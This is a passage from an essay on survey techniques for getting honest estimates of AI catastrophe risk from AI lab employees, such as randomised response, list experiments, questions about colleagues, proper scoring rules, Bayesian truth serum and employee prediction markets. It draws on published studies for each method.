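Noise without fixed limits, such as a bell curve, removes the certainty but doesn't help much in practice. With a standard deviation of 12 points, somebody who believes 5% could report 95, but this is extremely unlikely. A standard deviation of 50 points would hide even extreme views fairly well, but it would raise the standard error of the average to 2.6 points, which is large if the average is around 10%. A compromise is to cap answers at, for example, 30% before adding noise, so that an employee who believes 90% reports like one who believes 30%. The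 researcher would then underestimate the average, but could disclose this in the results.

### A test against a known vote

Researchers rarely know the truth about a sensitive question, so they can't easily check whether randomising makes answers more honest. They had a chance to check in November 2011, when Mississippi voted on an amendment declaring that life begins at conception. In a poll the day before, only 44% of likely voters said they would oppose the amendment, but 57.6% of voters voted against it. Apparently, many people had been unwilling to admit their opposition.

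Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, later telephoned 2,655 people who had voted in that election. They chose 19 counties where opposition had been unexpectedly strong and 65.3% had voted "no". When asked directly, only about 30% of respondents said they had voted "no", and another 19% said they didn't know or refused to answer. Before asking the direct question, the interviewers had asked 943 of the same people to toss a coin and answer "yes" if it landed heads or if they had voted for the amendment. After adjusting for who had responded, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the direct question underestimated the "no" vote by an average of 24 percentage points across the counties, while randomised response missed it by 4. Fewer people, 13%, refused to answer under randomised response.

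This is the most encouraging result for randomised response, but it is hard to say why the method worked. The embarrassing answer was "no", and the coin could only force people to say "yes", so anybody who said "no" revealed that they hadn't voted for the amendment. Only supporters got deniability, and they didn't need it. Perhaps the procedure made people feel safe even though it didn't protect them, or perhaps it made the interviewer seem to expect a variety of answers.

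Many respondents also seem not to have used the coin as instructed. When the interviewers asked how a practice toss had landed, 65% of those who answered said heads. If the excess over half came from people who just said heads without tossing a coin, and they did the same on the real question, the estimate of the "no" vote would be 55% instead of roughly 63%. That is still much closer to the truth than the direct answers, but it would be off by 10 points in a study where the method did well.

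### Confessions from innocent people

Most other studies have no official result to check against, so researchers often assume that the method yielding more admissions gets more honest answers. The crosswise model does well by that standard. In *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model*, Schnell and Thomas compared 141 items from 33 publications and found that crosswise estimates averaged 4.9 points higher than direct ones.

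Höglinger and Diekmann tested the assumption by asking about things that almost nobody has experienced. In a survey of 1,685 members of a German online panel, they asked about having received a donated organ and having had Chagas disease, a tropical infection. Of about 550 people asked directly, none reported a transplant and two reported Chagas disease. The crosswise model's estimates were 8% and 5%. Its estimate of excessive drinking was also 12 percentage points higher than the estimate from direct questioning, which researchers would previously have taken as a sign of more honest answers.

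Random clicking could be a simple explanation for such false positives. Random answers pull a crosswise estimate towards 50%, so if 16% of respondents clicked at random, 8% would appear to have a trait that nobody has. Höglinger and Diekmann found no single cause, and suspected a mix that included birthday questions that didn't have the expected odds and people rushing through the instructions. Whatever the cause, the effect is largest for rare views. If 16% of the example lab's staff clicked at random, the estimate would rise only from 30% to 33%. At a lab where 5% were worried, it would rise to 12%, and a journalist could report more than twice the real level of concern.

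Höglinger and Jann, in *More is not always better*, went further by giving people a chance to cheat and then asking whether they had. They recruited 6,505 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and offered a $2 bonus for winning an online dice game. In one version, participants privately predicted the roll and then reported whether they had been right. Nobody could identify individual cheats, but only a sixth of participants should have won by chance, so Höglinger and Jann could calculate that about 25% had cheated. In the other version, participants had to roll a six, and the website's record of the rolls showed that about 5% cheated.

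Only 10% of the cheats in the prediction game admitted it when asked directly. The crosswise model raised this to almost 30%, but it also classified about 11% of honest players as cheats. Its overall estimate of 15% was the closest to the true 25%, but more than half of that 15% came from people who hadn't cheated. Someone who checked only the total would have concluded that the method worked. In the recorded game, about 70% of cheats admitted it when asked directly, and none of the indirect methods did better.

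Höglinger and Jann also tried a version that sometimes instructed people to tick "yes" regardless of the truth. It produced a slightly negative estimate of cheating in the recorded game, which is possible only if some people refused to tick "yes" when told to. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments that point to a likely reason. The randomisation made respondents worry that an innocent answer would look like an admission, so estimates were sometimes lower than those from direct questions.

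Online participants paid a few dollars are a poor guide to how lab engineers would behave. Engineers should find a coin toss and a conditional instruction easy to understand, so they might follow the instructions more accurately. But they also have far more to lose than the participants did, and fear might make them less likely to comply.

### Why it matters who adds the noise

In an organisation, the fear that John and colleagues describe can destroy the protection completely. Of the example lab's 160 "yes" answers, 70 come from unworried staff who got statement B. If half of those 70 write "no" to avoid looking disloyal, 125 "yes" answers remain and 90 of them come from worried people, so anyone who wrote "yes" has a 72% chance of being worried. If all 70 write "no", every remaining "yes" comes from somebody who is worried. The worried staff can foresee this, so they write "no" as well.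 The estimated share of worried staff also falls, to 12.5% with 125 "yes" answers and below zero with 90.

*Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) models a survey as a game between people who fear retaliation and those who might retaliate. In theory, randomised response is no better than asking directly, because respondents flip the coin themselves and can ignore the result. Hard garbling still protects respondents because the software produces false "yes" answers whatever anyone does.

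Chassang and Zehnder tested the theory on 720 students in Lausanne in 2015. Hard garbling beat direct questions, as predicted, but randomised response worked much better than the theory predicted. In a second set of sessions, they let participants learn from other people's experience, and behaviour moved towards the theoretical prediction. In the paper's earlier version, Chassang and Zehnder (2019) concluded that organisations can't rely on randomised response as a regular tool. A lab might get good answers from its first survey but worse ones each year after that, as staff discussed what had happened to people who wrote "yes".

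Another laboratory study, *Eliciting Private Information with Noise* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2013), found significantly more truthful answers with randomisation than without it. But the answers as a whole contained less information, because the extra truthfulness didn't make up for the added noise.

### Harassment reports from garment workers

The best field evidence for hard garbling comes from a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. In a phone survey, Boudreau and colleagues asked 2,245 workers at two of its factories whether their direct supervisors had threatened or harassed them. They randomly assigned workers to nine combinations of survey methods. Some got hard garbling, some got a friendly chat first to build trust, and some didn't have to name their supervisor or team.

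| Behaviour by supervisor | Reported when asked directly | Relative increase with hard garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% |

The chat and the omission of team names had only weak effects. That matters for lab surveys, which often rely on a promise not to collect names or teams. Workers seem to have cared more about whether a recorded answer could be held against them.

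No one knows how much harassment really took place, so this study, too, assumes that more reports mean more honest reporting. The relative increases differ widely, but each is between 4 and 5 percentage points. A small, constant share of workers making false complaints would produce the same pattern, and Chassang and Zehnder found a slight but persistent bias from false accusations in the laboratory. Still, it seems more likely that most of the increase is real, because workers only had to answer a question and couldn't get a procedure wrong as crosswise respondents do. A follow-up trial, *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, was designed to compare higher and lower rates of garbling across several factories.

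Harassment is also something that happened to the worker, whereas a risk estimate is an opinion. A worker who hides harassment knows what they are hiding, but an engineer who wavers between 5% and 15% can settle on 8% without feeling dishonest, and garbling gives them no particular reason to reconsider.

### Would lab staff trust it?

AI engineers would ask who controls the random numbers. If a web page on the company's network generates the coin toss, the company could log the result and undo the protection. Staff who know that OpenAI has searched internal messages for leakers have reason to worry about this. Warner's method and the crosswise model avoid the problem because employees can use their own coins or their mothers' birthdays, although a close colleague might know the birthday.

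Hard garbling requires much more trust, because respondents give a true answer and have to believe that the software will garble it before anybody stores it. Until then, they have only a promise of protection, as in a confidential survey. An outside organisation could run the software and publish the code, but employees would still have to believe that the published code was the one in use. Hard garbling prevents the cheating that a coin toss allows, but respondents can't verify it the way they can verify a coin toss.

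Even perfect randomisation may give respondents too little protection. Most US lab employees work at will, so a manager who wants to get rid of worried staff doesn't need proof. If the manager's suspicion that someone is worried rises from 30% to 56%, that could be enough to deny them a promotion. Deniability helps more in a lawsuit or a newspaper story, where someone has to show what the employee believes.

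Repeated surveys make this worse. If employees toss new coins each quarter, someone who says "yes" twice has a 79% chance of being worried, and someone who says it three times has a 92% chance. Using a birthday instead of a coin avoids this problem because the birthday never changes, so employees give the same answer until they change their minds. Hard-garbling software could likewise alter the same people's records each time.

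### If people don't follow the procedure

A researcher can check for confusion by including a statement that is false for everyone, such as "I have worked here for more than 20 years" at a lab founded in 2015. If the crosswise estimate for that statement is 8%, the estimate for catastrophe is probably wrong too. If the same people are clicking at random on both statements, the researcher can also tell roughly how wrong it is. This check doesn't detect answers distorted by fear, because nobody is afraid to deny having worked somewhere for 20 years.

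To test whether fear keeps staff from answering candidly, the researcher could randomly assign half of them to be asked directly and the other half to a protected method. A higher estimate from the protected half would suggest that some people hid their views when asked directly. But at the example lab, with 200 people in each half, the gap would have to be about 15 points to be distinguishable from chance with Warner's method, and about 10 with hard garbling. If a third of the worried staff denied their views when asked directly, the true gap would be 10 points, which Warner's method would probably miss and hard garbling would have about an even chance of detecting.

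Errors caused by fear and confusion can also cancel out in a Warner estimate. Frightened people who always say "no" pull the estimate down, and careless people pull it towards 50%, so a plausible 30% could result from two large errors. Hard garbling fails more simply. If 30% of staff are worried and a third of them still say "no", the estimate is 20%, the same as an ordinary survey would give, with some noise added. As long as few people exaggerate, a regulator can treat that 20% as a rough minimum.

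None of these methods gets answers from people who never open the survey. At the response rates in the first example, the estimate would centre on 22% instead of 30% even if every respondent followed Warner's instructions. With only 216 respondents, its standard error would be about 6.5 points. Randomisation would reduce non-response only if the promise of deniability persuaded more of the worried staff to take part, and they would have to understand and believe that promise before seeing the first question.

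## List experiments and questions about colleagues

In a list experiment, employees only have to count, whereas randomised response works only if they follow an unfamiliar procedure and hard garbling works only if they trust the software. The researcher randomly splits the staff into two halves. One half reads a short list of neutral statements and reports how many apply, but not which ones. The other half does the same with that list plus a sensitive statement. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, trace the method to a 1984 dissertation by Judith Droitcour Miller.

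### A list for lab staff

At the example lab, the form might say "How many of these statements do you agree with? Please give only the number."

1. People will probably be living on Mars by 2050.
2. Fusion plants will probably supply some homes with electricity by 2040.
3. Most people will probably still drive their own cars in 2040.
4. Most children will probably still learn from human teachers in 2050.
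5. The chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is above 10%.

The short-list group sees only the first four statements. Because chance decided who got which list, the two groups should agree with those four about equally often, so any difference between their average counts comes from the fifth:

$$\hat\pi = \bar Y_{\text{long}} - \bar Y_{\text{short}}$$

If the short-list group averages 2.0 and the long-list group 2.3, the estimate is that 30% of staff are worried.

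The neutral statements need to be chosen carefully. These are all forecasts, so the fifth doesn't stand out much, and a manager is unlikely to know an employee's view on fusion. Someone who expects rapid change will tend to agree with the first two and disagree with the next two, which keeps most counts away from the extremes.

Extreme counts are risky for respondents because they reveal individual answers. A count of "5" shows that an employee agrees with every statement, including the one about catastrophe, while "0" shows that they reject it, which could be awkward on a team that takes extinction seriously. If half the staff agreed with each neutral statement, independently of the others, about 12 of the 200 people with the long list would agree with all four, and about four of those 12 would also agree with the statement about catastrophe. If those four answered "4" to protect themselves,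 the estimate would fall by 2 percentage points.

Answering "4" isn't entirely safe either. A manager who knew that 30% of staff were worried, but nothing about their other opinions, would conclude that somebody who answered "4" had a 63% chance of being worried, slightly higher than the 56% for somebody who answered "yes" under Warner's method.

### The two assumptions

The estimate is right on average only under two assumptions. The first, "no design effects", is that adding the fifth statement doesn't change anyone's answers to the other four. The second, "no liars", is that people who agree with the sensitive statement include it in their count.

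Small design effects can badly distort the estimate. As Blair and colleagues note in their supplementary materials, some respondents may lower their whole count towards zero to distance themselves from the sensitive statement. If one in ten people in the long-list group took one off their count, an estimate of 30% would drop to 20%, and unworried people could cause this as easily as worried ones. In a lab, people who sit together may also compare forms, notice that only some mention catastrophe, and work out what the survey is for.

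Researchers can detect some design effects. An extra statement can raise a person's count by one or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. So if 70% of the short-list group count at least two statements and only 60% of the long-list group do, and the gap is too big to be chance, the fifth statement has changed how people answered the others. Blair and colleagues tested for such effects in the 166 list experiments for which they had enough data, and 160 passed. They warn that researchers may not have published the failures. But *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) found that most of the applications it examined violated the method's assumptions. Its analysis allowed for respondents lying, so a pass on the design-effects test doesn't contradict its finding.

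Lying is harder to detect. *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022), which used a list experiment, explains that no statistical test can rule it out because the researcher neither sees anyone's answer to the sensitive statement nor knows the true one. *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) offers a partial check, asking the same people directly as well. Among those who openly put the risk above 10%, the long list should raise the average count by exactly one. If the increase is only 0.6, something has gone wrong. But this check covers only people who were willing to speak openly, and the researcher is more interested in those who weren't.

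The Mississippi election study also included a list experiment. Its results are somewhat reassuring because they came closer to the actual vote than direct answers did, though with wide margins of error.

### How many people it takes

Those wide margins are the method's main weakness. Only half the respondents see the sensitive statement, and their opinions about Mars and fusion obscure their answers to it. If σ is the standard deviation of the neutral counts, and those counts are unrelated to worry about AI, the standard error is

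$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{short}}} + \frac{\sigma^2 + \pi(1-\pi)}{n_{\text{long}}}}$$

With a standard deviation of 1 and 200 people in each half, the standard error is 10.5 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for a direct question. An estimate of 30% would have a 95% interval from about 9% to 51%. To match the direct question's precision, the researcher would need about 21 times as many people, or 8,400, which is more than LinkedIn lists for the whole of Anthropic. Treating the 400 as the entire safety staff instead of a sample only reduces the standard error to 10.3 points.

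Published list experiments are a little more precise because answers to their neutral statements vary less. Blair and colleagues calculate that with 2,000 respondents, a typical list experiment has a standard error of 4.1 points, compared with 1.1 for a direct question. The list experiment would need 28,000 respondents to match the direct question's precision.

One of their examples shows this noise. A survey of 1,927 people after Kenya's 2007 election included one list experiment on whether respondents had received money from a party or politician, and another on whether money had changed their vote. The published counts imply that about 20% had received money and about 23% had voted for somebody because of it. The second group can't be larger than the first, so at least one figure is wrong, even though the survey was nearly five times the size of the example lab.

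Miller's double list is the simplest improvement. The researcher writes a second list of four neutral statements, and everyone answers both lists. The sensitive statement is in list A for half the staff and in list B for the other half, and the researcher averages the two estimates. Since everyone sees the sensitive statement once, the variance halves, as if the sample had doubled. At the example lab, the standard error falls from 10.5 to 7.4 points.

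It falls further, to 5.5 points, if people's neutral counts on the two lists correlate at 0.5. But this correlation also weakens the protection, because the researcher sees both of a person's counts. If everyone's neutral counts matched perfectly, an extra "1" on the longer list would reveal a person's view. Someone who has just read about an AI catastrophe in the first list may also answer the second more guardedly.

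### How much people hide

List experiments are noisier than direct questions, but they can still be the better choice if enough people would lie when asked directly. Blair and colleagues looked for every list experiment up to the end of 2017 and compared 264 of them with direct questions on the same topics. When researchers had expected people to hide something, direct questions understated it by an average of only 3.5 points, according to the paper's *Errata*. When they had expected people to overclaim, the overstatement averaged 12 points.

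The averages hide large differences between topics. People seemed to report racial and religious prejudice about as often when asked directly as in list experiments. They overstated their support for authoritarian regimes by about 14 points and understated their criticism of those regimes by 8. Criticism of a regime is probably the closest comparison for lab staff, who also have to consider how someone with power over them might react. The comparison is imperfect because dissidents risk prison, which is much worse than an engineer losing shares.

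Blair and colleagues argue that people misreport only when four conditions hold: they have someone in mind, such as an employer; they think that person could work out their answer; they believe that person prefers a particular answer; and they expect to suffer for giving a different one. At a lab whose chief executive publicly warns of catastrophe, staff may see no preferred answer, or may even feel pressure to exaggerate the risk. If some employees understate their worry and others overstate it, the errors partly cancel in the total, and a list experiment could find no bias.

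The *Errata* put the direct-question bias needed to justify a list experiment at 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 respondents and 3.9 with 2,000. At the example lab, a single list would typically be more accurate than a direct question only if the direct question understated the worried share by more than about 10 points, which would require more than a third of worried staff to deny their view. For a double list, the threshold is about 7 points, or a quarter of worried staff. If lab staff hid their views as much as critics of authoritarian regimes do, a double list would be slightly more accurate than a direct question, and a single list would be less accurate.

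Many researchers have ignored this arithmetic. In 98 of the 264 studies, a direct question would probably have been more accurate, and only 59 were large enough both to improve the estimate and to show reliably that people were hiding something. This bias is especially hard to detect in a small organisation. To have an 80% chance of detecting it with 400 people, it would have to be about 29 percentage points, which means nearly all of the example lab's worried staff would have to be lying.

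### Asking about colleagues

Researchers can also ask employees what their colleagues think, for example, "How many of your ten closest colleagues put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 above 10%?" They then average the answers and divide by ten to get a proportion. Respondents don't have to name anyone or state their own view.

The best evidence for such questions comes from elections. Before the 2016 US presidential election, Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues asked people in two national polls what percentage of their social contacts would vote, and for whom (*Asking about social circles improves election predictions*, 2018). Contacts meant friends, family, colleagues and other acquaintances respondents had communicated with in the past month.

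In one poll, the question about contacts predicted the candidates' vote shares with an average error of 1.6 points, compared with 3.3 for the question about respondents' own intentions. In the other, the error barely fell, from 2.3 to 2.2. Both polls did worse at predicting the gap between Clinton and Trump. The state results are more relevant to a lab because the samples were small. One poll averaged 44 respondents per state and picked the right winner in 77% of states using the question about contacts, compared with 61% using people's own intentions.

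Asking about other people reduces noise because each respondent effectively reports on several people, whereas a list experiment adds noise. In the election polls, this kind of question cut the standard errors for the two main candidates by about a third, as much as if the pollsters had at least doubled their samples.

The method has held up reasonably well since then. *Asking about social circles improves election predictions even with many political parties* (2022) reports better predictions in the Netherlands and Sweden, and CSH's *Why Traditional Polls Were Wrong About Trump* (2025) counts eight elections in which the question about contacts beat the usual one. But in 2020 the method wrongly pointed to a narrow Trump victory in the Electoral College, though Galesic noted that it seemed to have a lower average error across states than traditional questions.

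CSH, the research institute where Galesic works, also found that asking about all voters did slightly better still in the 2024 US and Austrian elections. A lab survey could similarly ask what share of all safety staff are worried. Researchers can also use such predictions to score people's own answers for honesty. But staff who don't know most of their colleagues would have to base their predictions on rumours and open letters.

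### Does it work inside a lab?

This question's main advantage is that it can provide information about people who never open the survey. At the response rates in the first example, a direct question would give an estimate of 22% worried when the true share is 30%. If everyone's ten closest colleagues were a random mix of the staff, and everyone knew those colleagues' views, worried and unworried respondents would both report three worried colleagues on average. The estimate would then be 30%, even though worried staff were less likely to respond.

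Friends resemble each other, which removes part of this benefit. Suppose half of a worried employee's closest colleagues are also worried, compared with 21% of an unworried employee's. The same respondents would then give an estimate of 28%, which is still much better than 22%. The estimate would fall to 22% only if worried and unworried staff were never close colleagues.

*Network topology effects on the social circle polls* (2025) examines this problem more generally and finds that the advantage of social circle polls over ordinary polls depends on how divided the network is and on the relative sizes of the two camps. The method did especially well when opinion was evenly split. But the model assumes that people report their contacts' views accurately, which is doubtful at a lab.

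Voters often know whom their friends support, but an engineer may know that a colleague worries about AI without knowing whether the colleague's estimate is 8% or 12%. People who don't know tend to assume that others agree with them, in which case a question about ten colleagues collects the respondent's own opinion ten times. Colleagues also hide their views from each other, and an employee who would tick a box on an anonymous form might still say nothing to coworkers. If 30% of staff are worried but a third of them never mention it at work, the estimate will be 20%, even if everyone answers honestly.

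Well-known colleagues cause a different error because many people count them. Suppose ten of the example lab's worried staff are so prominent that 60 people list each of them among their closest colleagues. Those ten would fill 600 of the 4,000 places on everyone's lists, and the estimate would rise to 39%. If they were unworried instead, it would be 26%. *What Do Your Friends Think?* (2018) shows mathematically that the error depends on how closely people's opinions are related to their number of connections. If Marks is right that senior staff at AI companies are more concerned, asking about colleagues would probably overstate concern.

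The researcher could avoid this by asking about the other members of the respondent's team. If everyone answered, each person would then count equally. But in a team of six with one worried member, five people would report one worried colleague and the worried person would report zero. Anyone who saw all six answers could tell that the zero came from the worried employee, so the researcher must not record which team an answer came from.

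### When to use something other than a plain question

How these methods compare with a plain anonymous question depends mostly on why the plain question fails. The table shows the average estimate each would give at the example lab, where the true share is 30%. It assumes that everyone answers the lists honestly, that half of a worried person's closest colleagues are also worried, and that nobody is unusually prominent.

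| Situation | Plain anonymous question | Double list (standard error) | Question about ten colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers and nobody hides | 30% | 30% (7 points) | 30% |
| A third of the worried lie to the survey only | 20% | 30% (7 points) | 30% |
| A third hide their view from colleagues only | 30% | 30% (7 points) | 20% |
| A third hide their view from both | 20% | 30% (7 points) | 20% |
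| Nobody hides, but 40% of the worried and 60% of the others respond | 22% | 22% (10 points) | 28% |

A double list experiment is worth considering if many employees would lie even on an anonymous form and the researcher can survey several hundred employees. It suits a survey across several labs better than a survey of one lab, and it is useless for a single team.

The question about colleagues is easy to add to a plain survey. If 22% of respondents say they are worried but respondents estimate that 28% of their colleagues are, worried people may be avoiding the survey or lying to it. A few outspoken colleagues could produce the same gap, so the gap is a reason to investigate further, not a corrected estimate.

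## Payments and scoring rules that reward honest estimates

Deniability removes a reason to lie, but it doesn't give employees a reason to think hard about whether the risk is 5% or 15%. Researchers can give them one by paying for good estimates. This is fairly easy if the outcome will be known within a year, but much harder if the question is about a catastrophe by 2050.

### Events with a known outcome

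Suppose a researcher asks staff for the chance that their lab will report a serious safety incident to a regulator in the next 12 months. A year later, the researcher can score each answer against the outcome. A scoring rule is "proper" if people get their best expected score by stating what they truly believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the stated probability *q* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

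Someone who believes the probability is *p* should expect a score of

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

Respondents can't change the first term on the right. The second is zero if they state their true belief and positive otherwise. An employee who believes 20% therefore expects a score of 0.16 from answering 20% and a worse score, 0.1825, from answering 5%.

Some reasonable-looking formulas don't have this property. If the researcher used the plain difference instead of its square, the same employee would expect a penalty of 0.32 for the honest answer and only 0.20 for answering 0%. Anyone who thought an event was less than 50% likely would minimize their expected penalty by answering 0%.

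The Brier score also stops being proper if the event is human extinction. Nobody can spend a prize after extinction, so a respondent who wants the money cares only about futures in which people survive. The penalty in those futures is *q*², so the best answer is 0% whatever the respondent believes. People could still collect after a smaller catastrophe, but at 5% interest, $22.50 paid in 2050, 24 years from now, is worth only about $7 today.

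### Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT published Bayesian truth serum, a scoring rule that doesn't require knowing the outcome. Each respondent answers a question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share (the geometric mean of everyone's predictions), so answers that are more common than people predicted score higher. Respondents also earn points for accurate predictions.

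At the example lab, 30% of staff would honestly answer "yes" when asked whether they put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. If everyone had predicted that 20% would answer "yes", a "yes" would earn log(0.30/0.20) = log(1.5), about 0.41 with natural logarithms. A "no" would earn log(0.70/0.80) = log(0.875), about −0.13.

An unworried employee who knew those totals in advance would do better by lying. But respondents don't know the totals when they answer, and their own opinion is evidence about them. Suppose staff think it equally likely that 10% or 50% of employees at their lab are worried. An employee's own worry is evidence for the higher figure. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, a worried employee should predict that 43% of colleagues are worried, and an unworried employee should predict 24%.

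The worried employee therefore expects "yes" to be more common than the average prediction, because unworried colleagues pull that average down. If everyone else is honest, both kinds of employee expect a higher score for telling the truth. A worried employee's expected score is 0.20 for "yes" and −0.19 for "no", while an unworried employee's is 0.03 for "no" and −0.45 for "yes".

The result depends on strong assumptions. Respondents must start from the same view of how opinion might be distributed, revise it correctly and expect others to be honest. There must also be enough respondents that one answer hardly changes the totals. A worried employee who feels like a lone dissenter breaks the first assumption, because they don't expect "yes" to be surprisingly common. Publishing the results can also weaken the incentive. If everybody knows that 30% answered "yes" last quarter and correctly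 predicts 30% again, both answers score log(1), or zero.

### Admissions by psychologists

In a 2012 study, Prelec and two colleagues tried the method on a sensitive subject. They emailed 5,964 academic psychologists at US universities, and 2,155 responded to an anonymous survey about ten questionable research practices. The researchers promised to donate to charity on each respondent's behalf. They told one group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were, as judged by Prelec's scoring rule.

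| Practice | Admitted in the ordinary survey | Admitted with truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Claiming to have predicted an unexpected finding | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Not reporting everything a study measured | 63.4% | 66.5% |

After correcting for the ten comparisons, only the increases for stopping early and for falsely claiming to have predicted a result were clearly larger than chance. The method tended to have a larger effect for practices that respondents found harder to defend, where one would expect the most lying.

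The researchers couldn't tell how much of the increase came from the scoring rather than from asking people to be truthful. They also assumed that more admissions meant more honesty. That assumption failed badly for the crosswise model, but it is safer here because respondents only had to answer a direct question.

The psychologists received a link to Prelec's article but no details of the formula, so most of them probably took it on trust that lying would cost a charity money. AI engineers would be more likely to read the article and look for flaws.

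### Predicting other forecasters

In reciprocal scoring, a forecaster earns more the closer their forecast is to the median forecast of a separate group. If forecasters expect that group to be careful and well informed, their best strategy is to look for the right answer themselves. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Reciprocal Scoring* by asking 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases, oil prices and the weather. One randomly chosen group competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes, another for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of expert forecasters, and a control group's prizes depended on luck.

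On the main measure, the two scored groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the control group. On a second measure, which also covered people's stated uncertainty, scoring against the actual outcomes worked slightly better.

Karger and colleagues then asked two teams of forecasters with strong records how 13 policies would affect US Covid deaths. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, and their forecasts of total deaths were too low. In August 2020 their median forecast for that year was 280,000 deaths, and almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 deaths, and nearly 317,000 people had died by late September.

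The method also has a serious flaw as a way to find out what lab staff believe. At the example lab, 70% of staff put the risk at 10% or below, so the median is no higher than 10%. A worried employee who knows this and believes 40% would still score best by forecasting 10% or less. Of the 19 Covid forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the average difference was only 15%. The forecasters had less reason to adjust their answers than a worried minority in a lab would, because they respected the people they were trying to match.

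Private information causes the same problem. An insider who has seen an alarming test result earns more by ignoring it if the other group hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Large teams help with an obscure article, but not with a test result that a lab has shown to three people. Reciprocal scoring therefore suits forecasts based on public evidence better than forecasts based on secret results, and outsiders want insiders' estimates mainly because of those results.

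### How a stake changes a sincere judgment

Assigning people a side in a negotiation can be enough to produce a motivated belief. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews several experiments in which pairs of students read the same file about a motorcycle accident and then negotiated a settlement, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant. Before negotiating, each student privately guessed how much a judge had awarded, and an accurate guess earned a small bonus. The plaintiffs still guessed considerably higher than the defendants.

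In one of these experiments, some pairs of students learned which side each of them was on before reading the file, and 28% of those pairs failed to settle. Other pairs learned their sides only after reading it, and 6% failed to settle. The stakes were the same in both cases, so the difference seems to arise because people who already have a side when they read give more weight to the evidence that supports it.

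Lab employees nearly always receive their shares before they read the safety results. A researcher can't reverse that order, but could show the same results to outside experts with no stake in the lab and compare the two groups' estimates. If the outsiders' median estimate is 15% and the staff's is 5%, motivated belief could explain the gap, though the staff may also understand the results better.

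Babcock and Loewenstein found that bargainers showed less of the bias, and settled more often, when they first listed the weaknesses in their own case. A survey could ask each employee to write down the best reason their estimate might be wrong before they choose a number. Nobody seems to have tested this on estimates of AI risk, but the extra question would take only a few minutes to answer.

People can have a stake in an outcome even when their own money isn't involved. Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 law students randomly assigned to one side of an injury case, note that earlier research found overconfidence and self-serving judgments in people who merely represented a client. Loyalty to a lab could have a similar effect on employees who own no shares.

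### Employee prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. A price of 30 cents for a contract that pays $1 suggests that traders collectively put the chance at about 30%. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) studies markets that employees used at Google, Ford and an anonymous basic materials company.

The markets were fairly accurate. In a more detailed working paper, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) reported that Ford's market predicted weekly car sales with a mean squared error 25% lower than the company expert's, although the sample was too small to rule out luck. Google's markets were open to all employees and covered over 60% of the company's quarterly goals. When traders bet heavily against one goal, hiring a senior executive, a manager joked at a company meeting about being "shocked and outraged by the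 lack of brown-nosing". Google then changed its plans and filled the post that quarter.

But Google's traders were too optimistic about their own company. The bias was strongest in markets on whether projects would finish on time, where the optimistic contracts were overpriced by roughly 24 percentage points after allowing for other pricing errors. Members of a project's team and their friends were especially likely to bet on good outcomes. They may have believed in their projects or wanted to impress management, and we can't tell which from the trades. Cowgill and Zitzewitz's working paper also reports some optimism in Ford's markets on new car features, but the published summary mentions the bias only at Google. The third company mostly asked about outside events such as commodity prices, and its markets showed almost no bias.

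This is a bad sign for asking a safety team whether its own safeguards will work. But experienced traders bet against the optimism at Google, and it had largely disappeared by the end of the two and a half years of data. Other employees who understood the technology corrected the project teams' errors, so a lab market would probably need traders from outside the team whose work is in question. That correction also depended on the feedback traders got from seeing their results every quarter, which a market on catastrophe by 2050 would not provide.

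Traders at Google also influenced each other. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that trades were strongly correlated among people who sat within a few feet of each other. It also found that new employees were more optimistic, and that the bias grew on days when Google's shares rose. The later working paper found that this effect faded within days and attributed it to swings in mood rather than to employees' growing wealth. A lab that surveyed its staff just after a successful stock market listing might get unusually optimistic answers.

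*Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) reports that Google later started a new internal market. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four cases in which senior managers asked for a market to be shut down or limited after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle. A lab's managers might well react the same way to a market that put the chance of a serious safety failure at 40%.

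### Small prizes and large shareholdings

If a researcher pays each respondent $1,000 minus $1,000 times their Brier score, an employee who believes the risk is 20% but answers 5% loses $22.50 on average. For the engineer in the earlier example, who has $840,000 in unvested equity, a one-in-37,000 increase in the chance of dismissal would cancel out the $22.50 gained by answering honestly. To outweigh a 2% chance of dismissal, the researcher would have to offer about $750,000 per respondent instead of $1,000. Whistleblowers can sometimes earn that much or more, but they are paid for evidence of misconduct rather than for estimates.

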